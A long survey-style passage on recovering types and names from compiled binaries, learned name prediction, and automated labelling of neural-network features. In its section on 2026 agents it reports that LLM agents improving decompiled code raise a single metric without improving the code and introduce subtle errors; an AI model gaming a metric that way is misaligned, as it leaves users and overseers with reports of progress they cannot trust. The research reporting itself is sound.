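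The tag `#FileDescriptor` is the closest thing here to a claim about purpose. It comes from a description of `close` that someone gave Retypd in advance, not from the machine code of `close_last`. The constraints propagated that description back to `field_4`. The programmer's name for the field, `handle`, is lost, though "file descriptor" arguably tells the reader more. If the program contained its own copy of `close` and no signature matched it, Retypd would probably still find the linked list but lose the tag.

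### Why `malloc` needs a polymorphic type

The C function `malloc` allocates a block of memory and returns a `void *`, a pointer that can refer to any type of data. If a tool gave `malloc` one fixed result type, it would merge the types of every block the program allocates this way. A list element would then appear to have fields from a login session and a network buffer.

Retypd instead gives it a polymorphic type, one with a variable that each call can fill in differently:

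malloc : ∀τ. size_t → τ\*

Retypd infers a polymorphic type for every function. For example, `malloc` takes a size and returns a pointer to τ, for any type τ. Retypd creates a new τ for each call, so blocks from different calls can have different types. It treats every function this way because many programs define their own allocators or wrap `malloc` in another function. A function's type can also relate one parameter to another. For `memcpy`, it requires the type of the source data to be a subtype of the type at the destination.

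On 160 test binaries, the types Retypd inferred were on average 0.54 steps from those in the source code, on a scale with a maximum of 4. The static version of TIE had scored 1.58 and the older tool SecondWrite 1.70, though on narrower sets of programs.

### Why no tool can always recover the source types

Noonan and colleagues scored Retypd against the types declared in the source code, which sometimes penalized it unfairly. In the chat client Miranda, many functions declare two parameters with generic Windows types and immediately convert them to something more specific. A tool that infers the specific type describes the code accurately but doesn't match the declaration.

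Bosamiya, Woo and Parno (2025), in *TRex*, argue that the source types are the wrong target altogether. They present four pairs of C functions. In each pair, both functions compile to identical machine code (with GCC 13.2, optimised for 64-bit x86):

| One function | The other | What the machine code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inverts the bits of an unsigned 8-bit number | Inverts the bits of a signed 32-bit number | Size and sign |
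| Returns the address of character `i` in a text | Adds two 64-bit integers | Whether a value is a pointer |
| Uses two separate local integers | Uses one record with two integer fields | Whether variables belong together |
| Adds 1 to a copy of `n`, `n` times over | Multiplies `n` by 2 | Which operations the programmer wrote |

Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. To recover source types in general, a tool would have to return the declared types of every program, given only the compiled code.
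2. A tool that gets the same input twice can't return two different correct answers.
3. Some programs with different declared types compile to identical code.
4. Therefore any tool is wrong about at least one program in each such pair, and no tool can recover source types in general.

A single pair is enough to establish the third premise. Bosamiya and colleagues give several pairs to show that the cause is common programming patterns rather than one unusual case.

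Information from outside a function's code can help identify its variables' types. If a caller passes the address of a string to the function in the second row, the first argument is evidently a pointer. Watching the program run might show the same thing. Bosamiya and colleagues accept that such context can resolve the ambiguity in their examples. But they argue that it only enlarges the tool's input, and that someone could construct similar pairs for the larger input unless the extra information is so rich that it reveals the answer.

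They don't construct such a pair, but their third one seems to be enough. Both functions take an integer and return an integer, so any caller would compile to the same code whichever one it used. The complete compiled programs would then be identical and behave identically when run, so no context from the program could show whether the programmer had declared a record.

The conclusion rules out a tool that is always right, but it doesn't establish how often a good tool has to be wrong. Bosamiya and colleagues also don't count how often these ambiguities arise in real programs.

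### Types as lists of operations

Bosamiya and colleagues instead aim to construct types that fit the program's observable behavior, whether or not the programmer declared them. Their tool, TRex, uses structural types, each of which is a list of observations about a variable: the sizes in which the program copies it, the operations it applies to it, what the variable points to and what lies next to it in memory. If the program performs a 64-bit addition on a variable, TRex records "supports 64-bit addition" and doesn't yet choose between a signed integer, an unsigned integer and a pointer.

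People want to read C, so at the end TRex rounds each structural type to ordinary C types. A variable that the program multiplies probably also supports division, because C has no basic type that allows only one of them. More exactly, TRex looks for the smallest set of basic types that together allow every observed operation. Let the vector b have a 1 for each observed operation and let each column of the matrix A list what one basic type allows. The task is then to find the smallest selection x, made up of zeros and ones, such that

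Ax ≥ b

This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. TRex approximates a solution by starting with all the basic types and repeatedly removing the one that allows the most operations, as long as the rest still cover everything observed.

On a linked list with an integer first and the pointer second, TRex gave this result:

```c
struct t1 { uint32_t field_0; t1* field_8; };
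```

The source code declared the first field as a signed integer. The only operation TRex found on it was widening with zeros, which suggests an unsigned integer, and nothing in the compiled code contradicts that. Hex-Rays, Ghidra and Binary Ninja all reported a pointer to a plain four-byte value instead of a record.

TRex doesn't support polymorphic types. Bosamiya and colleagues found them useful only in a few toy examples, whereas Noonan and colleagues, who developed Retypd, consider them essential for real programs. No one has fairly compared TRex with Retypd, because Retypd is not available and Bosamiya and colleagues report that the public reimplementation failed even on small examples. TRex also analyses each function separately, so it doesn't yet have to connect the many callers of `malloc`.

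### TRex against Ghidra

The main test used 108 programs from GNU Coreutils, a set of basic Unix commands, and 17 from the SPEC CPU 2006 benchmark. TRex did better than Ghidra on all the Coreutils programs and 15 of the SPEC programs, and its average score was 23.25% higher.

The score is a new one. Ordinary accuracy treats every wrong type as equally wrong, but an analyst who mistakes a pointer for a number is in more trouble than one who gets a sign wrong. The new metric therefore compares the inferred type with the source type through a series of questions, in order of importance, and stops at the first disagreement. As a formula,

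f = p₁ × (1 + p₂ × (1 + p₃ × (…)))

where each p is 1 if the types agree on that question and 0 if they don't. If the source type is `uint64_t`, an unsigned 64-bit integer, the possible answers include:

| Inferred type | Score | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `char*` | 1 | It is a pointer |
| a record | 3 | It is not a basic type |
| `double` | 4 | It is not an integer |
| `int64_t` | 5 | It has a sign |
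| `uint64_t` | 6 | – |

When both types are pointers, the comparison continues with what they point to, so scores can go above 6.

The order of the questions reflects what the three researchers find most frustrating in their own work. They tried five other orders at random, and the ranking of the tools stayed the same. The percentage is harder to interpret, because a trivial baseline that reports only each variable's size already scores well above zero:

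| Average score | Size only | Ghidra | TRex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreutils | 2.58 | 3.02 | 3.75 |
| SPEC | 2.71 | 3.32 | 3.94 |

Over that baseline, TRex gained about 2.7 times as much as Ghidra on Coreutils and twice as much on SPEC. Compiler optimisation also affected TRex much less. Ghidra's average on Coreutils fell from 2.99 without optimisation to about 2.2 with it, while TRex's stayed between 3.3 and 3.5.

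The test was easier than real work in one respect, because both tools received the correct location and size of every variable. It also still scored answers against the source types, although Bosamiya and colleagues argue that no tool can fully recover them. By the stricter standard of an exact match, only 21% of TRex's answers on Coreutils were right, compared with 9% of Ghidra's. For some of the misses, the inferred type presumably fits the code as well as the source type does, as with the unsigned field above.

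### Learned type prediction

A model can also learn from programs whose types are known and then predict the types in a new one. *TYGR* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) represents each function's data flow as a graph and trains a neural network to classify the function's variables by type. On 64-bit x86 programs, the network got 76.6% of all types right, but only 45.2% of record types.

*Practical Type Inference* (Seidel, Thomas and Rieck, 2026) describes XTRIDE, a system closer to a signature file. XTRIDE takes the words and symbols on either side of a variable in decompiled code and looks them up in a database of similar passages with known types. It tries several lengths of context and gives more weight to long matches and to passages that occur with few different types. It takes about 0.04 milliseconds per function. A correct answer from XTRIDE is more useful than one from TRex because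 it is a real type from the database, with the programmer's field names. XTRIDE can return no type when its confidence is low, much as FLIRT leaves doubtful functions unnamed.

XTRIDE got 90.15% of types right on a standard collection of programs. It got 98.26% right for functions that were also in its training data and 68.66% for the rest, which implies that nearly three quarters of the test variables came from functions in the training data. Zhu and colleagues had warned about this kind of overlap, citing a finding that 52% of the functions in the same collection are duplicates. They built their own collection without duplicates, so their 76.6% can't be compared directly with XTRIDE's 90.15%.

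Records in unfamiliar programs are harder still. On a set that included Coreutils, `wget` and `grep`, XTRIDE recognised 25% of the variables that were records or pointers to records. When Seidel and colleagues enlarged its database and added a quarter of the functions from the test programs to its training data, the share rose to 78%. They explain that XTRIDE can't return a type that isn't in its database, and they recommend using it where the same libraries keep turning up.

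Bosamiya and colleagues see this dependence on familiar code as a reason not to rely on prediction. Analysts mostly work on programs whose source they can't get, so they can't check whether a program resembles the training data. Malware authors even have an incentive to make sure it doesn't.

The TRex paper shows how fragile a prediction can be by testing ReSym, a tool that uses language models to read decompiled code. The test took a function that walks a linked list and randomly renamed its variables 100 times, which doesn't change what the function does. ReSym found the right type in 32 of the 100 versions when the pointer to the next node was the first field of the record, but in only 2 when it was the second. TRex reads machine code, so renaming variables in the decompiled code can't affect it.

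ReSym did much better on whole programs. Its published code was incomplete, so Bosamiya and colleagues wrote the missing part. Under a scoring rule that made allowance for variables a tool had left without a type, ReSym averaged 3.68 on Coreutils against 3.82 for TRex, and 3.99 on SPEC against 3.95. Average quality is therefore a weaker objection to prediction than not knowing which answers to trust. Bosamiya and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, since TRex can work out that a record has a `field_0` and a `field_8`, and a learned model could propose better names for them.

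## Predicting names with learned models

Type inference can establish that `v3` in `sub_401200` is a signed integer, but no rule derives a name from that type. A programmer could still reasonably guess `len`, because `v3` holds the result of `strlen` and many programmers give such a variable that name. Lacomis and colleagues built DIRE on this kind of regularity. Programmers tend to write similar code in similar situations and to use the same names in it, so a model trained on enough code with its names intact can suggest names for code that has lost them. In the invented source, the variable was called `n`, so `len` would be a reasonable guess but would not match the original name.

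### Making the training data

A model learns to name variables from examples that pair a decompiled function with the programmer's names for its variables. Lacomis and colleagues produced these pairs automatically. They compiled C projects from GitHub with debug information and decompiled the binaries to get code with the original names. Then they stripped the debug information and decompiled again to get the same functions with placeholder names.

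The hard part is working out which placeholder belongs to which name. The decompiler uses debug information for more than names, so the two versions can have different types and even different structure. One loop came out like this (slightly tidied), first without debug information and then with it:

```c
v1 = 0;
while (v1 <= 9) { v2 += v1; ++v1; }

for (i = 0; i <= 9; ++i) z += i;
```

The machine instructions underneath are the same in both cases. Lacomis and colleagues therefore identified each variable by the addresses of all the instructions that use it:

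| Without debug information | With debug information | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| `v1` | `i` | 492, 49E, 4A1, 4A5 |
| `v2` | `z` | 49E |

Two variables in one function very rarely share a set of addresses, and the researchers skipped those that did. An earlier method compared the two texts using rules of thumb and matched only 72.8% of variables correctly.

In *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, Pal, Bajaj and colleagues deleted the type information from the debug record before decompiling and left only the names, so that the rest of the output would stay the same.

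Nobody ever named a network's features, so a model that labels them can't learn from millions of known names as DIRE did.

### Variables the decompiler invented

Decompiled code often has more variables than its source. For example, a decompiler may turn `return x + 5;` into three statements that declare `v1`, set it to `x + 5` and return it. Other extra variables appear because the compiler created a temporary value or duplicated a variable to make the program faster. In DIRE's data, the median function had five variables, and three of them had a name in the source.

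An invented variable has no correct name, but it can have a helpful one. Lacomis and colleagues point out that `sum` would be more informative than `v1` in this example, while `filename` would be misleading. They gave DIRE the option of keeping the placeholder and left invented variables out of the scoring. The score therefore covers three of the five variables in a typical function, and a misleading name for either of the other two does not lower it.

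### Four models for variable names

**DIRE** (2019) takes in each function both as a sequence of code tokens and as a syntax tree, which records how the statements and expressions nest. One neural network processes the tokens in order. Another passes information along the branches of the tree and between all the places where the same variable occurs. A third combines the results and generates each name in pieces, such as `dest` and then `Addr`. DIRE reproduced the programmer's exact name for 74.3% of variables. The tree contributed little, since the tokens alone gave 72.9%.

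DIRE's input also included function names, which a stripped binary doesn't provide. In the published examples, functions keep names such as `file_mmap`, and the model links each function's name to every variable inside it.

DIRTY, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2022, uses a transformer to predict types and names together from decompiled code. Pal and colleagues report that it got 66.4% of names right on its own test data, compared with 57.5% for DIRE.

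Pal and colleagues built **VarBERT** to address a shortage of training data. Decompiled code with known names takes a lot of work to produce, because somebody has to get each project to compile. They therefore started with ordinary source code, which is plentiful, and trained a transformer to fill in blanked-out words in 5.2 million C functions from the Debian Linux distribution. They then trained it further on decompiled code. Each time a variable occurs, VarBERT predicts a name from a fixed list and also predicts whether the variable comes from the programmer or the decompiler. An analyst can use the second prediction to merge variables the decompiler invented into the real ones. On optimised programs, VarBERT predicted the exact name about 54% of the time, with either IDA or Ghidra as the decompiler.

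VarBERT picks names from a fixed list, so it can't produce a name that isn't on it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues give an example in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*, from a program that sends a network packet. One variable, which holds the length of a packet header, was originally named `ip_hdrlen`. That name wasn't on the list, and VarBERT predicted `duk_len`, where `duk` comes from an unrelated program in the training data.

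Their own system, **GenNm** (2025), fine-tunes language models that already know source code, the largest being Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. It writes names token by token, so it can assemble `ip_hdrlen` from familiar parts. Two further steps address other weaknesses:

- After the first round of training, Xu and colleagues ran the model on its own training data and collected its mistakes. They then trained it to prefer the programmer's name to the one it had produced.
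- GenNm names the variables of each function separately at first. It then passes these names along the program's calls and predicts again, so a name that is clear in one function can help with its callers and callees.

On two collections, GenNm's precision was 5.6 to 11.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier systems. For variables whose names never occurred in the training data, it scored 22.8%, compared with 8.5% for VarBERT and 17.3% for ReSym. GPT-4 without special training had precision 11.3 points lower than GenNm's, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

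### Function names

A function's name usually describes the result of everything it does, including what happens in the functions it calls. *SymLM* (Jin, Pei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a device's firmware. The code in `analogRead` mostly shifts bits left or right, and the informative part is a call to `adc_read_value`, which reads a voltage from a sensor input. A stripped binary doesn't contain the name `adc_read_value` either, so a model has to use that function's code.

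SymLM predicts a function's name from its instructions and those of its callers and callees. It starts from an earlier model, Trex, which learned what instructions do from short simulated runs that recorded the register values before and after each instruction. SymLM outputs the name as a set of words from a fixed vocabulary.

Researchers usually score such predictions word by word. Precision is the share of predicted words that occur in the real name, recall is the share of the real name's words that the model predicted, and F1 combines the two:

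F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the real name is `gc_ide_check_dir` and the prediction is `check_dir`, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. SymLM's average F1 was 0.655 on functions from 27 open-source projects.

Jiang, Jin and Lin (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, replaced the fixed vocabulary with a language model. Their system, SymGen, generates a function's name from its decompiled code. They trained Code Llama first to summarise decompiled functions, using summaries that Code Llama itself had written from the source code, and then to fill in the function's name. SymGen's F1 averaged 0.277 across four types of processor and 0.380 on 64-bit Intel and AMD programs. SymLM averaged only 0.105 on the same test; its published scores are much higher than SymGen's, but they came from a much easier test. SymGen's F1 was about four times as high with decompiled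 code as with assembly.

Most of these models need separate training for each type of processor. Achamyeleh, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *AGNOMIN* to avoid this. Its input is PCode, the processor-independent form into which Ghidra translates instructions. It represents each function as a graph of its branches and loops, places that graph inside a larger graph of the program's calls, and predicts a set of words for the name. On 396,096 functions, its precision was up to 27% higher than that of XFL, an earlier model, and its recall was up to 56% higher than SymLM's. When trained on two processor types and tested on a third, it had about 6% higher recall than its closest competitor. These gains are relative to other models, and a large gain over a weak model can still leave most names wrong.

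### Why a predicted name is a guess about convention

When a model names a variable, it is in effect estimating what programmers usually call a variable in similar code. It can therefore produce names that no analysis of the instructions could derive, but those names are good evidence about the program only to the extent that the program is typical.

In the packet-sending program, VarBERT gave the name `buffer` to a variable that the programmer had called `packet`. The code passes this variable to `memset`, which fills a block of memory. Xu and colleagues found more than 500 cases in the training data where `memset` received a variable called `buffer`, and only 25 where it received one called `packet`. `buffer` was therefore the better guess, and it isn't wrong, but a reader can't tell from it that the data is going out over a network.

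Other guesses are worse. One of DIRE's published examples is a function that opens a file, and these are its main lines:

```c
if (!V3)
  return fopen(*V1, V2);
...
fd = open(*V1, 577, 384);
```

DIRE named the third parameter `create`, but the programmer had called it `is_private`. The number 384 is a clue to the programmer's meaning, because it is a Unix permission code that allows only the file's owner to read or write it. `create` sounds plausible because 577 includes the instruction to create the file if it doesn't exist. But `fopen` also creates a missing file when opening for writing, so an analyst who believed the name would misunderstand what the parameter controls.

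Better models will make fewer mistakes like this one, since the evidence is in the code. In other cases the evidence is missing. A model given only the compiled `set_key`, for instance, has no basis for choosing `key` over `username`, because the source compiles to the same code with either name. Jiang and colleagues give a real example, a function called `set_uint32` that stores a 32-bit unsigned number at an address. After stripping, the decompiled code shows only a four-byte value of unknown type being written to memory, so nothing in it supports the word `uint32`.

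A wrong prediction is also hard to spot, because a predicted name like `create` looks just like one chosen by someone who could see the source code. But a prediction that differs from the original isn't necessarily bad. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that two developers pick the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time, so even an expert who fully understood the function would often fail an exact-match test.

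### Unfamiliar functions and unfamiliar software

The older scores depend heavily on functions that the models had already seen. These are the shares of exact names for variables:

| Model and test data | All functions | Functions absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| DIRE, own data | 74.3% | 35.3% |
| DIRE, DIRTY's data | 57.5% | 31.8% |
| DIRTY, own data | 66.4% | 36.9% |

On functions it had seen, DIRE scored 85.5%. Together these figures imply that nearly four fifths of its test variables came from such functions.

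Lacomis and colleagues defend this set-up on the grounds that they had removed duplicate binaries, and that the functions remaining in both halves of the data often came from shared libraries, which analysts also meet in practice. Pal and colleagues reply that analysts can already recognise known libraries with signatures, so a prediction model is useful only for new functions. Pal and colleagues' argument is stronger where a signature exists, because a byte match is much better evidence than a prediction. A model might still help when a library's bytes have changed too much for the signature to match. On a comparable part of Pal and colleagues' collection, with duplicates removed, VarBERT scored 50.7% and both older systems scored between 35% and 38%.

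Function-name models had the same problem. Jiang and colleagues found copies of one function in both the training and test data of an earlier system, AsmDepictor. Its developers had removed exact duplicates, but these copies came from different binaries and contained different addresses, so they counted as different functions. Jiang and colleagues therefore replaced the address-based names of called functions with neutral ones before comparing, and also removed functions that shared a source name. In all, 77.9% of their 2.2 million functions were duplicates. SymLM's score fell from 0.655 in its own paper to 0.105, largely because of this cleaning.

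The cleaning may have removed too much. Two functions can share a name and do different things, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and a new program usually contains some functions with common names. The score in everyday work is therefore probably somewhat higher than 0.277, but still far below the older scores.

New software can also differ from the training data in its subject. *DIRE and its Data* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2022) compares versions of DIRE trained on popular and unpopular GitHub projects. The version trained on popular code generalised better, which the paper attributes to the greater variety of names in popular code. The paper also examines names specific to a field, such as graphics or networking. A variable called `url` is more likely to appear near one called `http_request` than in code generally, but a model trained on all of GitHub favours names from the fields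 most common there. Given a program's field, DIRE predicted field-specific names 23% more often. An analyst can supply the field only after working out what kind of program it is.

Many analysts care most about malware. Jiang and colleagues tested SymGen on 812 functions from 16 Linux malware programs. Its F1 was 0.348, close to its usual score on the same type of processor, even though it was trained on ordinary open-source projects. However, the malware's source code is public, so it may have been in Code Llama's original training data.

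### Frontier models and agents in 2026

General-purpose language models can now name functions without special training. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) tested seven of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 15 small C programs written for the test. Each model received a stripped function's decompiled code, its local variables and its place in the program's call graph, and returned three ranked names.

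The models' first choices matched the original names exactly in 1.9% to 7.1% of cases, and their average F1 ranged from about 0.18 to 0.29. More than half of the predictions had no word in common with the real name. Some of these were still good, such as "matrix multiplication" for `mat_multiply`. Koller and Schmidt estimate that about one in seven of the predictions with no shared word meant something similar to the original, and that the rest were generally unrelated to it.

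Very different models did poorly on much the same functions, which suggests that the input limits their performance more than their ability does. Koller and Schmidt found that, excluding Ghidra's placeholders, the median function contained only two meaningful words from identifiers. They advise against judging the models' general ability from such a small, artificial collection. *REBENCH* (2026), a larger benchmark described in a later section, also reports low scores for openly available models.

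Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are about a year old, and in this test they couldn't explore the program themselves. No published study appears to measure how accurately the frontier models of late 2026 name functions, either one at a time or as agents working through a whole binary.

Recent work on whole programs measures things other than naming accuracy. *BinXSight* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) groups a program's functions into modules and has a language model summarise the most important ones. It groups functions by calls, shared data, similar code and closeness in the file, since functions from one source file usually end up next to each other. It then writes a description of the whole program, taking about 24 seconds for a binary of some 3,400 functions. Its main score, 0.61, measures how similar the description is to a reference summary. This score can't stand in for naming accuracy, because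 a description can be right about what a program does overall even if the system has misunderstood many of its functions.

Giving an agent more time also may not make its names reliable. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) reports that agents set to improve decompiled code lose focus over many rounds, find ways to raise a single metric without improving the code, and introduce subtle errors. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 48 published papers and lists invented findings and poor reproducibility among the field's continuing problems.

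In a whole program, an imprecise name can also distort later steps. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a malware function renamed from `sub_4016A0` to `unhookModuleExports`. The function removes the hooks that security software uses to watch a program, so the name is roughly right. But when the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which attack techniques the code used, it listed the correct one and four wrong ones. One wrong answer was stealing passwords through hooks, which the model had inferred from the name without seeing the function's code. Xuan and colleagues' agent therefore retrieves the code of related functions when it needs more evidence. It identified attack techniques with about 93% precision, but the researchers didn't score the function names it relied on.

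## Labels written from the texts that activate a feature

A model that predicts a function's name can read the function's code. The language models that label features, called explainers, usually receive only passages of text with marks on the tokens where the feature was active, and no information about how the network calculates the feature. This is a bit like naming `sub_401200` from a list of inputs it accepted, without opening it in a decompiler.

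### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the passages that activated it most, with one token per line and the neuron's activation next to each token. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Most of the labels scored poorly when GPT-4 had to predict a neuron's activations from its label alone.

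Part of the problem was that no short label fits a polysemantic neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the poor fit of automated labels among the reasons researchers moved from neurons to learned features. Some labels were also worse than they needed to be. According to the paper's credits, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

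Gao and other colleagues used the example again in 2024, this time as a feature active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI, the research group where most of Paulo's team work, uses this feature to show how a label can be wrong.

### From a corpus to a sentence

Paulo and colleagues label a feature in four steps:

1. They run ten million tokens of general text through the network in passages of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
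2. They choose 40 examples for the feature, each 32 tokens long. The active token can be anywhere in the example.
3. They mark the active tokens and write the activations after each example.
4. They give the examples to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.

For the "stop" feature, the explainer might receive lines like these (the sentences and numbers are invented):

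```
Whatever happens, don't <<stop>> filming.     ("stop", 9)
I told him, don't <<stop>> on my account.     ("stop", 8)
My phone won't <<stop>> ringing today.        ("stop", 5)
```

This format is much shorter and easier to read than one token per line. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

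EleutherAI also prompted the explainer, Llama, to reason step by step, and in some tests added a list of the words that the feature makes the network more likely to produce next. The scores hardly improved. Llama tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels, though EleutherAI suspects that a larger model might have done better.

The examples are also too short to include the cause when a feature depends on something several paragraphs earlier. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to label such features badly and leave them for future work.

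### Too broad and too narrow

A label can serve as a rule for predicting when the feature will be active. Here are two wrong labels for the "stop" feature, with what each would predict for three short texts:

| Text | The feature is | Label: "the word 'stop'" | Label: "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | active | active | active |
| The rain won't stop | active | active | inactive |
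| Wait at the bus stop | inactive | active | inactive |

The first text fits both labels, so it doesn't help find the mistake. "The rain won't stop" shows that one label is too narrow, and "Wait at the bus stop" shows that the other is too broad.

Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Suppose a corpus contains "stop" 1,000 times, including 40 times after "don't" and 20 times after "won't". The broad label covers all 60 places where the feature is active, so its recall is 1, but it also covers 940 places where the feature is inactive, so its precision is only 0.06. The narrow label covers 40 places, and the feature is active in all of them, so its precision is 1, but it misses the other 20, so its recall is 0.67.

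The explainer doesn't receive the bus stop example because all 40 of its examples are passages where the feature is active. A good explainer will probably mention that "don't" or "won't" comes before every marked word, but none of the examples contradicts the broad label.

The examples also don't show how far the pattern extends. If none of them contains "can't stop", the feature may be inactive on that phrase, or the sampled texts may not have included it. The simplest way to find out is to run the network on "I can't stop laughing" and look at the activation.

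### Strong and weak activations

Narrow labels often come from showing the explainer only the strongest examples. Suppose the "stop" feature usually reaches 8 or 9 after "don't" but only 5 after "won't". In a large corpus, the 40 strongest examples would all contain "don't", and the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would summarize them accurately.

When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and specific and described those examples accurately, but they didn't fit the rest of the feature's activity. Labels written from a random sample of all the activating passages covered more of that activity, but sometimes described the strongest examples less accurately. EleutherAI found the same in an earlier comparison on GPT-2, where labels written from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples did worse than labels written from a sample of all the activating examples. Bricken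 and colleagues at Anthropic had already shown their explainer examples from different levels of activation in 2023.

Sampling too widely can also produce poor labels. When Paulo and colleagues drew examples from each decile of the activation distribution, some of the labels were too broad to mean much. EleutherAI observes that a feature's weak activations tend to be less related to its main pattern. The weakest examples for the "stop" feature might include "never quit" or "kept going", and an explainer that tried to cover all the examples might write "words about ending or continuing".

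A label may not need to cover weak activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a 2026 study for the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If SAE features behave similarly, a label that fits only the strong activations may still describe most of a feature's effect on the network's predictions. Someone who wants to know every text on which a feature is active would need the broader sample.

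### A convincing label from the wrong corpus

Even a good sample can only represent the corpus it comes from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how misleading this can be. They ran sentences from several collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron. These are the results for neuron 221 of the last layer:

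| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or a bag |

A researcher who used only the Quora questions would have had good reason to label the neuron "questions about song meanings", and more Quora questions would probably have confirmed the label.

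Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron or sentences chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the high-activation sets and 14% of the random sets. Across four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

The annotators also examined sets of sentences that scored highest along random directions in BERT's activation space. Nobody would expect these directions to have a meaning, yet the annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets, about as often as for real neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction is a meaningful unit.

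Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar in meaning, whatever the direction represents. They also checked whether individual words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single collection, but only about 7% of pairs showed the pattern in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

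SAE features are probably less prone to this illusion. The BERT experiment used one activation for each whole sentence, and every sentence has some activation on every neuron. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, and the marks show the explainer which tokens activate it. Still, a narrow corpus could mislead an explainer about the "stop" feature. In a collection of recipes, most examples might be sentences like "don't stop stirring", and the label "cooking instructions about stirring" would fit nearly all of them.

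The choice of corpus matters more for large dictionaries because they contain more rare features. In Paulo and colleagues' ten million tokens, about 30% of the features in Gemma's 131,000-feature dictionary were active no more than 200 times, compared with around 10% in the 16,000-feature one. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to particular kinds of text. If all the examples of such a feature come from a few similar documents, the explainer can't easily identify which shared property activates it.

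Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets. The explainer could also write its own test texts, such as "can't stop" and "bus stop". Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. A model could then use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

Using the agents' descriptions, a language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is impressive compared with the 2023 results, but random text is an easy comparison. Even the broad label "the word 'stop'" would do well, because few random passages contain the word. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and wants the descriptions tested on less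 ordinary material, such as gibberish, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

### What a name-predicting model sees that an explainer doesn't

Code shows how a function handles inputs that nobody has tried. The decompiled `sub_401200` includes the branch that returns -1 when the text is longer than 32 characters, and a name-predicting model can use that branch even if no user ever enters text that long. An explainer can learn about a feature's rare behaviour only if the corpus contains text that triggers it.

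Some name-predicting models, including GenNm and SymLM, also use a function's callers and callees, which show how it fits into the program. The usual explainer gets no information about which parts of the network drive a feature or which later parts use it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated label based on the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

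The explainer's evidence is more direct in one way, because it consists of observed behaviour. A recorded activation of 9 on "stop" means the feature was active there. A name-predicting model has to work out from the code what the function would do, and it may misread the code, as DIRE apparently did with the parameter it called `create`.

### Labelling a feature without any examples

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained explainers on existing labels, much as DIRE learned from programmers' names. Their system reads no activating text when it labels a feature. It starts from an ordinary language model with a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations at one layer while the model reads the prompt:

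h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here h is the activation at a token of the prompt, v̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the activations at the chosen tokens, and α controls how strongly the direction affects them. The model then writes a label. Meng and colleagues trained the layers after that point to reproduce existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, using 12,000 to 48,000 pairs of directions and labels.

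They tested the system on features it hadn't seen, and had another language model judge whether the new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. These are the shares that agreed after training on 12,000 pairs:

| Model | A quarter of the way through the network | Deepest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% | 20.2% |

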